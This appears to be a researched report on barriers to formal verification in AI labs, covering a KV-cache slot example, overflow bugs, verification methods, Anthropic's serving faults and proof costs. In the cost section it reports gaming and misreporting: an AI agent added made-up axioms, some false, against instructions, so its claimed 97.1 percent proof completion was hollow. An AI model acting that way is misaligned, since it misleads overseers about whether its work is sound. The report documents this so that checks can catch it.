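# Barriers to formal verification in AI labs and chip companies: cost, expertise and tools

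## What formal verification is and what it requires

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program or chip design meets a specification for every input the specification covers. The specification is a precise logical statement of what the component must do and under which assumptions. Engineers have formally verified a C compiler, the seL4 operating-system kernel and parts of Amazon's cloud. Most software has no such proof, and companies that train AI models or design the chips for them use the method on only a few parts of their systems. The computer scientist Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that the reason is economic, because for most systems the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them.

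### A function that finds a memory slot

One small function from AI serving software is enough to introduce the basic concepts. While a language model generates text, it keeps some stored numbers (a "key" and a "value") for each token, or piece of a word, that it has already processed. This store is the KV cache. Giving every request one long continuous stretch of memory wastes space whenever the request turns out short, so current systems cut the cache into blocks of fixed size and hand them out as requests grow. A table records which blocks each request holds. AWS's *Padding and Batching with Block KV*, written for Amazon's own AI chips, gives the formula that turns a token's position into a place in memory:

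```
slot = table[pos / B] * B + pos % B
```

Here B is the number of tokens in a block, `/` is division rounded down and `%` is the remainder. In AWS's example B is 64 and a request holds blocks 10, 15 and 22. For position 100, the division gives 1, so the function looks up entry 1 (counting from 0) and finds block 15. The remainder is 36, so the slot is 15 × 64 + 36 = 996.

A slot outside the cache would be a serious fault, since the program would then read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else. Suppose there are N blocks, numbered from 0 to N−1. A specification that rules this out could read:

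```
assume   B >= 1
assume   pos >= 0, and pos / B is a valid index into table
assume   every entry of table lies between 0 and N-1
ensure   0 <= slot <= N*B - 1
```

The proof takes a few lines. If b is the table entry and r is the remainder, the slot is bB + r. By assumption, b is between 0 and N−1, and a remainder after division by B is between 0 and B−1. The slot is therefore at least 0 and at most (N−1)B + (B−1), which equals NB−1. AWS's sample pool has 1,024 blocks (N) of 64 tokens (B), so the highest possible slot is 65,535, the last one in the pool.

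Because other code writes the table, somebody has to show that the assumption about table entries holds when the program starts and that every operation on the table (allocating a block, freeing one, moving a row) preserves it. Such a property is called an invariant. The assumption can fail in real code. The open-source serving program vLLM never allocates block 0, so a 0 in the table marks an unused place. AWS's version for its own chips changes those zeros to −1 before the table reaches the code that reads the cache, which lets the hardware skip them. Both conventions are sound where they apply, but running the formula on an entry of −1 with a remainder of 36 would give slot −28.

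The specification is also rather weak, since a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it. A stronger one would require that different tokens get different slots. Half of that is easy: dividing a slot by B gives the block as the quotient and the offset as the remainder, so two tokens can collide only if they have the same offset in the same block. But the specification can't forbid two requests from ever holding the same block, because serving systems share blocks on purpose when two requests begin with the same text. It has to state when sharing is allowed, and no proof tool can supply that condition. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025), an interview study of people who do this work, found that in some projects writing the specification was a bigger bottleneck than the proof.

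### Where the proof breaks

The argument above uses integers with no maximum, but a signed 32-bit integer can be no larger than 2,147,483,647, or 2³¹−1. If a pool is large enough to contain block 33,554,432, that number is a valid table entry, but multiplying it by 64 gives 2³¹, which is one too large. On most machines the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648, so the slot is out of bounds even though every assumption holds.

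One repair is to add to the specification the assumption that NB is at most 2³¹, so that no intermediate result can overflow and the proof succeeds again. The other is to have the code convert the entry to 64 bits before it multiplies. The conversion must come first because NumPy, the Python library that does the arithmetic, multiplies a 32-bit array by an ordinary Python integer in 32 bits. vLLM stores table entries as 32-bit integers and slots as 64-bit ones, so the product would wrap before it reached the 64-bit array.

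A slot number is unlikely to overflow a 32-bit integer, since 2³¹ tokens would fill several terabytes for a single layer of the model. The address of an individual number can overflow much sooner. In AWS's sample layout, each slot holds 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers for the keys alone, so addresses reach the 32-bit limit at 32,768 blocks, or about 4 gigabytes of keys per layer at two bytes a number. vLLM's *triton_unified_attention*, which reads the cache on the GPU, uses 64-bit integers for the factors that multiply block numbers. FlashInfer, another library for the same job, requires 32-bit integers for its arrays of block indices. An engineer who combines such parts has to track where each width applies.

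Bugs of this kind have got past proofs before. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that a binary search from a well-known programming textbook fails on arrays of about a billion elements, although the textbook's author had proved it correct and tested it. The line that finds the midpoint adds two 32-bit positions, and the sum overflows. The error went unnoticed for two decades, and Bloch's own version in Java's standard library contained it too. OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) records a related fault in vLLM, which is used to serve AI models. Some of its GPU kernels (small programs that run in parallel on thousands of threads of a graphics processor) cut 64-bit sizes down to 32 bits, so they processed only part of their output. The rest kept whatever had been in GPU memory, possibly data from other users' requests.

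### Testing the same function

Exhaustive testing is practical for one configuration. With 1,024 blocks of 64 tokens, there are only 65,536 pairs of block and remainder, and a laptop can try them all in well under a second. Every test passes, but this doesn't show that the code is correct for a larger pool. If the entry, the position and the block size can each be any 32-bit value, there are 2⁹⁶ combinations, which would take about 2.5 trillion years to test at a billion tests a second. A tester who thinks of overflow will try a huge pool and find the bug at once. The proof doesn't depend on anyone having thought of overflow, provided that its model of the machine includes 32-bit integers.

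Tests have an advantage over proofs because they run the actual program, including the compiler, the libraries and the hardware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an AI agent tested a file-compression library with 105 million runs on randomly mutated inputs. Ten other AI agents had written the library in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs and checking them step by step). They had also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any input under one gigabyte. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the part that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code beneath every compiled Lean program. The cause of the memory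 error was again an overflow. The runtime added 24 to a requested size close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around, and the program reserved about 23 bytes for a vast read.

That runtime belonged to the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to guarantee what it appears to. For the slot function, the trusted base includes the specification, the model of machine arithmetic, the compiler, the chip and the proof tool. The model of arithmetic is easy to overlook. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) warns that a theorem about multiplication is worth little if the proof assistant's definition of multiplication is not the intended one, and the 32-bit case is an example of this problem. The proof tool can also be wrong. Proof assistants confine this risk to a small core, the proof checker, which accepts or rejects the finished proof regardless of how it was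 produced. The September 2026 release notes of Lean (2026) list three ways to prove a false statement, now fixed, one of which exploited an overflowing 32-bit counter, so Kleppmann's view that it was virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a checker was too strong. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter little to a team checking its own honest work, but more to one that accepts proofs from strangers or unreviewed AI agents.

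### Four families of method

The methods differ mainly in how much work falls to the user and how close the result comes to the running code.

**Model checking** searches all reachable states of a system, or of a simplified version of it, for a violation of a property. For the cache, an engineer might describe an allocator with three blocks and two requests, list the possible steps (allocate, free, share) and let the tool try every order. If some order leaves a freed block in a table, the tool prints the steps that lead there. The user has to write the model and keep it small, because the number of states grows very quickly with the model's size. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have used model checking for over a decade. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that it removed several design bugs early in development when the S3 storage service moved to stronger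 guarantees about reading recently written data. However, model checking usually checks the design, and the code may depart from it. AWS later built a tool that compares logs from running systems with the model.

**Automated verifiers** such as Dafny and Verus work on the code itself. The user annotates each function with its assumptions and guarantees, and each loop with an invariant. The verifier turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether certain formulas can be satisfied. For the slot function, the solver searches for values that meet every assumption and still put the slot out of bounds. If none exist, the function is correct. With 32-bit arithmetic, it could return the overflowing block number as a counterexample. Sometimes the solver gives up or runs for minutes. The product of b and B is a mild example of what causes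 this, because solvers handle products of two unknowns badly; fixing B at 64 makes the problem much easier. Sixteen of the 29 practitioners whose interviews Brugger and colleagues analysed raised slow performance, mostly as a complaint. The approach can still scale to important systems. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon used Dafny over four years to rebuild its cloud authorization engine, which decides who may do what and handles a billion calls a second.

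**Proof assistants** such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle require the most work from the user, who builds the proof step by step with whatever automation is available. But they can express almost any mathematical statement, including ones far beyond what a solver can handle. Amazon used one, HOL Light, to prove that optimizations to its encryption code were correct. Those optimizations raised throughput by up to 94 percent. The property can also be as simple as the one above. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, mentions a Google engineer's proof that an array index in an image decoder always stays within bounds, so the decoder can safely skip the check at run time.

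**Equivalence checking** proves that two programs or designs, usually a simple one and an optimized one, give the same results. With B fixed at 64, a programmer might replace the division with a bit shift and the remainder with a bit mask, which is often faster. The two versions agree for every position from 0 upwards but differ at −1, because division in C rounds towards zero and the shift normally rounds down. The check therefore fails until someone states that positions are never negative. The user needs to specify little beyond a reference version, but an optimized version that passes the check will share any mistake in the reference. Floating-point code is harder to compare because reordering a sum changes its rounding. Equivalence checking is common in hardware, and *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) lists it among the techniques that researchers have applied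 to the protected areas of processors.

### From one function to an AI lab's systems

The slot function is in the middle of a stack of hardware and software. The chips are at the bottom, along with the firmware that starts and manages them. Compilers translate a model into instructions for those chips, and GPU kernels do most of the arithmetic. Above them, training code spreads one computation over thousands of processors, and serving code schedules users' requests. Access control determines who can read the model's weights or change any of the other layers. A single write to AWS's cache passes through several of these layers. The scheduler allocates blocks, and the serving code computes the slots and pads the request to a size for which the compiler has built a program. A kernel then passes the slots to the chip's copying hardware, which skips any slot marked −1. A proof about the slot formula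 assumes that all of these other steps work correctly.

Cost, expertise and tools make it hard to move from a five-line proof to proofs about such a stack. In the study by Brugger and colleagues, 19 of the 29 practitioners said that the work demands a lot of expertise, 13 complained of immature tools, and 10 raised the balance of cost and benefit, one of them calling verification "ridiculously expensive". Most of the participants were academics and over half helped to develop the tools they used, so their views are, if anything, likely to favor the method. Brooker and Desai, writing from inside a company that has paid for formal verification for years, name much the same obstacles.

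The three barriers arise at different steps of the work. Cost is the first, when an engineering lead picks a component and sets a budget, and it arises again whenever the code changes and someone must repair the proof. Expertise becomes a barrier during staffing, when the project needs people who can write the specification and the proof. Tools become a barrier when the team looks for a verifier that handles the language, arithmetic and hardware its code uses.

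## Choosing which parts of an AI lab's systems to verify

A company can usually afford to verify only a small part of the systems it runs. That part has to matter enough to justify the expense, and someone has to be able to write down what it should do. Most of the code in an AI lab doesn't meet both conditions.

### What practitioners look for

The best evidence on how people choose a target is the interview study by Brugger and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They approached 56 people with experience of deductive verification, which includes automated verifiers and proof assistants but not model checking. They interviewed 30 of them for about an hour each and analyzed 29 of the interviews, because one interviewee turned out to lack relevant experience.

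Interviewers asked where verification is most and least useful. Of the 29 people interviewed, 22 named criticality, or how much depends on the code being right, as a key criterion. Eleven said that verification needs well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. Nine considered whether a proof was realistic, eight considered how widely the code is used, and six considered its size and complexity. Four wanted code whose proofs would be easy to maintain, which meant code that seldom changes and is "self-contained", like a library.

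These numbers count only the participants who mentioned each consideration in their interviews. The seven people who didn't name criticality may well think it matters. Only four tied the choice of target to maintenance, but that count understates the concern, since 12 raised proof maintenance at some point. The researchers found participants mainly through their own contacts, and only three of the 30 described themselves as software developers or proof engineers. However, 27 of the interviews covered projects at a company or with an industrial partner. The projects mostly concerned algorithms, cryptography, security and systems code. Machine learning was not a common subject, so applying the criteria to an AI lab is an extrapolation.

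The study reduces the complaints to five barriers:

1. Verification often fails a cost-benefit analysis.
2. Specifications and annotations add a great deal of complexity.
3. The work takes expertise and a different way of thinking from ordinary programming.
4. Automation saves effort but takes control away from the user.
5. Proofs are hard to maintain as the code changes.

Choosing what to verify is hard because practitioners like to start early, while they can still shape the code to suit the proof, but also prefer code that has stopped changing. One solution is to choose a part with a stable requirement, even if its code changes. For example, the kernels around a KV cache may change with every new model, but the rule that a freed block belongs to no request stays the same.

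Self-containment is harder to achieve. Eight interviewees described trouble where verified code meets unverified code, and an AI lab's programs depend on a lot of unverified code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) traced the dependencies of a reference AI stack and found 11,508 packages with about 392 million lines of code. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, so the stack is roughly 45,000 times as large.

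Since the interviews, AI has changed how much some of these criteria matter. Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that models' ability to write proofs improved sharply in late 2025. Size and maintenance should count for less if a model can write and repair most of the proof. Clear requirements should count for more, because a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification.

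### From cryptography to research scripts

Cryptography comes closest to the ideal target. The code is critical, widely used and fairly self-contained, and a public standard defines what it should do. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a way of agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Network protocols can be similar. Galois' *High Voltage* is an attempt to verify the roughly 1,200 lines that set up a connection in WireGuard, the encrypted networking built into Linux, against the protocol's specification.

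A lab has little reason to repeat such proofs when it can install a verified library, but switching to one can take work. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, has few users. Its interface differs so much from that of the popular OpenSSL library that developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it.

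Access control is at least as critical, because it protects the model weights. Amazon's verified authorization engine shows that it is feasible to prove properties of the decision procedure. But even if the engine applies every rule correctly, the wrong people can get the weights if a rule names the wrong group. A lab that rents its computers from a cloud company would probably do better to verify its own rules against a specification such as "no account outside this list can read this storage". An SMT solver could look for an account and a combination of rules that violate it. People still have to supply the list and keep it current.

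Sandboxes confine code that a lab doesn't trust, including code that its models write. Roughly, the property to verify is that a program inside can reach only the files, memory and network addresses it has been granted. That is easy to state but hard to verify because the software that enforces it is large. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts Linux at about 40 million lines of code, its built-in virtualization module KVM at 150,000, and Firecracker, Amazon's program for running small virtual machines, at 50,000.

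It may be easier to verify one route by which data can leave a lab's network. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests network infrastructure with a proof that a machine or an AI agent can't upload more than a set amount of data. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte file of weights would take 1,000 days. The proof would have to cover a counter and the code that blocks traffic, which is manageable, but it wouldn't cover other routes.

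Serving code is more promising than its size suggests because, as Donaldson points out, it has an unusually clean specification for a large system. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes the next token as a well-defined function of the weights and the preceding tokens. His Keystone project, a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL, aims to prove that a fast serving program with a paged cache and shared prefixes computes that function. Rounding makes the specification less clean, because someone has to decide how far the program's numbers may differ from the exact ones. Keeping one user's data away from another's is a separate property that doesn't depend on rounding.

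GPU kernels are short, and a simple reference version can serve as the specification, but rounding complicates verification and engineers often rewrite kernels for new chips. Narrower properties, such as every memory access staying in bounds, are easier to verify.

Training loops are critical because a run is very expensive, but no one can specify "the model learns well." Faults are also hard to see. CloudKites AI Lab's *Numbat* (2026), an account of building a machine-learning stack from scratch, reports that a defective run rarely fails and instead produces a slightly worse model. Suppose a program splits a batch into one part of 100 tokens with an average loss (the error that training reduces) of 2.0 and another of 300 tokens with an average of 3.0. Averaging the two averages gives 2.5, while the average over all 400 tokens is 2.75. Neither version crashes, and a proof helps only after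 someone has decided which average the training run should use. CloudKites used an established implementation as its specification and tested its own results against it. Some parts of a training system do have simple requirements. Loading a checkpoint should restore exactly what the program saved, and a data loader should deliver each example once per pass.

Research scripts meet almost none of the criteria for verification. A researcher may change a script several times a day and run the final version only once. Often nobody knows the right output in advance, because the experiment was designed to find it.

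### Three faults in Anthropic's serving systems

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail a set of real failures that helps show what proofs could have prevented. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made the Claude models' answers worse. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

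From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. The fault affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. The share grew after a routine load-balancing change on August 29 and reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so users sent to the wrong server tended to stay there.

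The property to verify is that short-context requests go only to short-context servers and long-context requests only to long-context ones. An automated verifier such as Dafny could have proved this for the function that picks a server, and a model checker could have explored how sticky routing and load balancing interact. Both would have relied on the servers being labeled correctly. Thinking of the property would have been harder, because someone would have had to know in advance that the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. The misrouted requests satisfied a more obvious property, that no request may go to a server whose context window is too small, because a short request fits easily in a million-token window.

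On August 25 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. A usable specification would require the optimized code to produce the same probabilities as the plain code, within some tolerance, under every configuration that the servers accept. A ban on Thai in English answers would be a bad specification, because a user may ask for a translation. Checking that the optimized and plain code are equivalent would involve floating-point code running on many chips, and the tools for that are weak. If the cause was a forbidden combination of settings, a small solver-based check of the configuration would have been enough, but Anthropic doesn't describe the setting, so it's impossible to tell.

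Claude picks each token from only the most likely candidates. The last fault had appeared by December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token and added a workaround. The token was dropped because some steps compared probabilities in 16 bits and others in 32. As an invented example, the two highest probabilities might be 0.3010 and 0.3015. At this size the 16-bit format can hold only multiples of 1/512, so both become 0.30078. If one step computes the maximum in 32 bits as 0.3015, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that high, it drops even the most likely token.

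In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem, and it removed the workaround. Removing the workaround exposed another bug. The approximate top-k operation, which quickly finds the most likely tokens, sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked on ordinary processors, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

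The specification requires only that the highest probability among the returned tokens equal the highest probability overall. It lets the approximation be wrong about unlikely tokens, as intended. But a proof that Anthropic's source code met this specification would have succeeded without preventing the fault, which came from XLA, the compiler that turns the program into TPU instructions. Catching the fault with a proof would have required a verified compiler or an equivalence check between the source and the compiled program, and either would need a formal model of the TPU. Comparing the two maximums while the program runs would take far less work, though the same compiler would also translate the comparison and could introduce an error there too.

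Only the first of the three faults was clearly one that ordinary verification tools could catch. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of production systems and better debugging tools. It also switched to an exact top-k operation after finding that this was no longer prohibitively slow. The exact version is easier to specify, which is a reason to consider simplifying a component before paying for a proof about it.

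### What labs verify in their own systems

There is little public evidence that frontier labs verify their own systems. The clearest case comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the model of that name, describes adding the SMT solver Z3 to TileLang, a language in which the lab writes GPU kernels. The compiler uses Z3 to analyze integer expressions, much like the slot formula in the previous section, so that it can check bounds, detect memory hazards and decide whether an optimization is safe. This adds only a few seconds to compilation. Z3 proves small facts that the compiler needs, but not that a kernel computes the right result.

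OpenAI designs its own chips, and its *Design Verification Engineer* advertises a job on the chip team. In the chip industry, "verification" usually means simulation and testing. Simplify's *Design Verification Engineer*, a copy of an OpenAI advertisement, describes mainly that kind of work and lists familiarity with "performance modeling, formal verification, or emulation" as desirable. So OpenAI values formal verification skills, but it is unclear from the advertisement where the team applies them. Anthropic has published Lean proofs for the protocol of FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model wrote a reply. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the tests used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

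Large technology companies that also develop AI have done more verification, mostly outside their AI systems. Microsoft's cryptography is one example. Lean's developers described two others in a June 2026 talk: Google's zerocopy team is building a way to attach proofs to low-level Rust code, and Amazon has deployed verified code for differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics so that they don't expose individuals. None of these examples is code for training or serving a model.

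Much of the news about AI labs and formal verification concerns other people's software. Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Google DeepMind used its AlphaProof Code system on the encryption library of the Signal messaging app, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Anthropic and OpenAI hope to verify the world's software with Lean. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Director, Formal Methods* advertises a job connecting researchers with AI labs, governments and operators of critical infrastructure. These projects are good evidence that labs have the models for formal verification and are interested in it, but they don't show whether the labs have verified the systems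 that hold their own weights.

AI labs may have formally verified parts of their systems without saying so publicly. Anthropic said in its postmortem that it doesn't usually share as much technical detail about its infrastructure as it did there, and a security team may not want attackers to know which components have proofs.

### Who asks for proofs

In some industries, outside certification gives companies a reason to use formal verification. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets manufacturers use formal proofs to meet some objectives that would otherwise require tests. Common Criteria, the international scheme under which laboratories evaluate smart cards, requires formal evidence at its top two levels. A company in these markets can weigh the cost of a proof against the value of a certificate it needs before it can sell its product.

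AI labs face no obvious requirement to formally verify their systems. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models but doesn't prescribe proofs. The texts that do discuss formal methods for AI infrastructure are recommendations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* advises using them for the most sensitive components of facilities meant for purposes such as national security. Its design calls for fixed software with minimal features, which would make proofs much easier to write and maintain than in an ordinary lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, treats formal verification mostly as research that could support stricter audits later. Government or corporate customers might already ask for more in private contracts, whose terms rarely become public.

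Demand for verifying shared open-source code, such as the serving programs that many companies run, is weak for another reason. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a free-rider problem in which every user gains from a proof but the maintainers bear most of the cost. Grants pay for some of this work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds Keystone, and RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology funds the WireGuard project. If these projects succeed, a lab could get verified components without paying for the original proofs, though it would still have to fit them into its own systems.

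## Estimating what a proof will cost

Past projects don't provide a standard price for verifying a component. Assuming a proof engineer costs $200,000 a year including overheads, verified code cost about $15 a line in one well-known project and $530 a line in another, both from before AI-written proofs. AI labs probably pay higher salaries, which would raise both figures in proportion. The gap comes largely from differences in the kind of code and in what each project counted, so a project lead should check those differences before using either figure.

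### Proofs written by hand

The developers of seL4 recorded their effort in unusual detail. According to Klein (2009), the proof took about 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports in *Proof Statistics* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof has 200,000 lines. That makes 23 lines of proof per line of C, and 435 lines of C per person-year. Both ratios slightly understate the effort, because the proof covered only 7,500 of the lines of C and left out the code that starts the machine. For the verified lines, the ratios are 27 and 375.

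At $200,000 a year, 20 person-years cost $4 million, or about $530 per verified line. But about nine of those person-years went on tools, libraries and other groundwork that a later project could partly reuse. The remaining 11 cost about $290 a line. Klein forecast that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years, or $160 a line.

Writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years, and the proof took nine times as much work. Klein argues that the proof would add much less work the second time, with kernel and proof together taking eight person-years, against four for an ordinary kernel of the same size. The figure of four comes from a standard estimating formula, and eight is almost four times the 2.2 person-years the team actually needed to write the kernel. A 2016 blog post from the seL4 team, microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, estimated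 that verified software still cost two to three times as much as ordinary software.

The seL4 team also argued that its proof cost less than conventional certification, but its two estimates of the certification cost differ tenfold. Klein's rule of thumb for the second-highest level of Common Criteria is $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4. The group's statistics page lists $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million. The whole project, including design and coding, took about 25 person-years, which is $5 million at the salary assumed here. That is less than either estimate, but the saving is under half if the lower one is right.

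The most useful part of Klein's account for planning a proof is its breakdown of effort. The team connected an abstract specification to the C code in two steps, with a working prototype in between. The step from specification to prototype took eight person-years, and the step from prototype to C took less than three. Invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the first step, or about 6.4 person-years, which is more than half of the work specific to seL4.

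An engineer could get a better first estimate by listing the invariants and the operations that might break them than by using a price per line of code. If a cache manager has ten invariants and six operations, there are 60 cases to prove. Many will be trivial, but a seventh operation adds ten more, however short its code is. By contrast, a new function in a library of independent functions affects little else.

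That difference probably explains part of the low price of EverCrypt, a cryptographic library. According to Microsoft's *Project Everest*, EverCrypt has 23,000 lines of C and 18,000 of assembly, generated from 107,000 lines of code and proof in a language called F*. The work took roughly three person-years, or about $15 per line of finished code. The price per line is also low because it counts the 41,000 generated lines, which nobody had to write by hand. Generating code can also shift costs to maintenance. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers who have to integrate such code worry that their teams won't be able to maintain it.

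Tom's Hardware gives six years for CompCert, the verified C compiler, and twenty for seL4. The seL4 figure is actually in person-years, so the CompCert figure probably is too, which would put CompCert's cost at $1.2 million. Estimating remained hard even for people who had worked on such proofs. Eight years after the seL4 proof, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) still presented the estimation of verification effort as a research topic.

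### The proof that cost $467

Inc. Russia reported in 2026 that an AI tool had verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months.

The original is Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, and it describes something narrower. Their system, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. It didn't verify Signal's protocol. (Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code did prove properties of the protocol, in four weeks and at an undisclosed cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.)

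CryptoProver runs a coding agent, here using Claude Fable 5, and checks its work with the Rust verifier Verus. The run took 11.4 hours, cost $466.99 in model charges, and ended with 2,031 successful Verus checks and no errors. Three people working for five months is 1.25 person-years, which would cost $250,000 at the assumed salary of $200,000 a year, more than 500 times the model charges.

However, the agent had less to do than the three specialists. The researchers gave it the contracts, meaning the assumptions and guarantees of the library's public functions, and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. The agent wrote the internal specifications and proofs that connect the two. The specialists' five months presumably included writing much of what the agent received. Their success had also shown that the code met its contracts, so the agent was looking for a proof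 known to exist. A team starting a new project doesn't know whether a proof exists, and may spend weeks trying to prove something false.

CryptoProver also verified chacha20, an encryption library that nobody had verified before. This task is closer to what a lab would face. People wrote the specification from the public standard, and the proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the versions for processors that handle several numbers at once.

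The $467 also leaves out what the researchers spent learning how to run the agent. An earlier version of CryptoProver ran on the same library for 52 hours, at a cost of $1,452, and reported that it had completed 97.1 percent of the proof. When the researchers checked the result by hand, they found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had made up. Ten of those were false for some inputs. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail.

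An axiom is a statement that the verifier accepts without proof, so one false axiom can make a false theorem provable. For example, an agent could add an axiom that the slot function from the introduction always returns a slot inside the cache, but leave out the condition that the table entries are valid. Every proof that used the axiom would pass, even though an entry of −1 would still give a negative slot.

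The agent added axioms even though the researchers had instructed it not to, but it never broke the one rule that a program enforced, which was to leave the specification under proof unchanged. In response, the researchers built eight automatic checks. Fresh sessions of the same model then proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45. The three bills total about $1,960 in model charges. That is less than 1% of $250,000, but it doesn't include the audit, the design of the checks or the salaries of the eight people who wrote the paper.

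### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Writing the contracts takes a lot of work, which CryptoProver didn't have to do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project in which Anthropic and Theorem obtained specifications with little work by starting from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds generated inputs to a library and checks whether the library crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project collects these tests for open-source libraries, so somebody had already decided which functions to call and how.

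Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications that cover every input instead of only the inputs tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification requires the compiled program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude then proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries meet this requirement, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

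The proof couldn't succeed where the code was wrong. The project found hundreds of hidden bugs, according to РБК-Украина. In one, a counter fell below zero and could cause a write outside permitted memory during decompression. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which random testing is unlikely to try. A third depended on the order in which a program used its files. The project also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser. Claude fixed bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

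The result has conditions that limit its use to an AI lab. The proofs cover single-threaded programs that have all their libraries built in, running on RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers run x86 or ARM machine code instead, and serving software usually has many threads. The property is also weak, because a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

Even so, this is probably the cheapest way for a lab to begin. Many teams already have fuzz tests, and they can specify that the code never crashes without a long discussion about what it is for. Assertions in the test can strengthen the property. For example, a fuzz test for the block allocator could assert after every step that no freed block remains in a table, and the proof would then have to cover that as well.

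The project still needed people. Anthropic's report lists 15 authors, and if each had spent only a month on the project, that would add 1.25 person-years, or $250,000. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to lower the cost considerably.

### What the model's bill leaves out

Microsoft's work on its SymCrypt cryptographic library gives a good idea of the human work that remains. Ho and colleagues wrote 237,000 lines of Lean to verify 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 lines of Lean for each line of Rust. When they started, without AI, one layer of one algorithm took them about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalize, implement and verify another whole algorithm. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain because their tools improved over the same period. Part of the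 speed comes from tools they built themselves, including 29,000 lines of Lean for reasoning about Rust.

The human effort has moved to the parts that the proof checker can't check:

- **Specification.** The team copies each public standard into Lean almost line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. It runs the result on official test cases and proves general properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. An AI lab's own code rarely has a public standard to copy.
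- **Models of the machine.** Fast cryptographic code uses special processor instructions. The team describes their effects in Lean from the manufacturers' manuals.
- **Review.** A person has to read the main theorems and assumptions, but can skip the proofs.
- **Checking time.** A proof can be correct and still too slow to check. Ho and colleagues count slow proofs about large functions among the problems that still need people.

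Failed attempts also cost money. Fiducia's *claude vs student rocq proof* describes a developer who ran Claude on a difficult Rocq proof for four days, sometimes with several agents at once. After more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, and about $3,000 in charges, five lemmas remained unproved. This nearly complete proof is worth much less than a complete one because the theorem depends on those lemmas, and any of them could be false.

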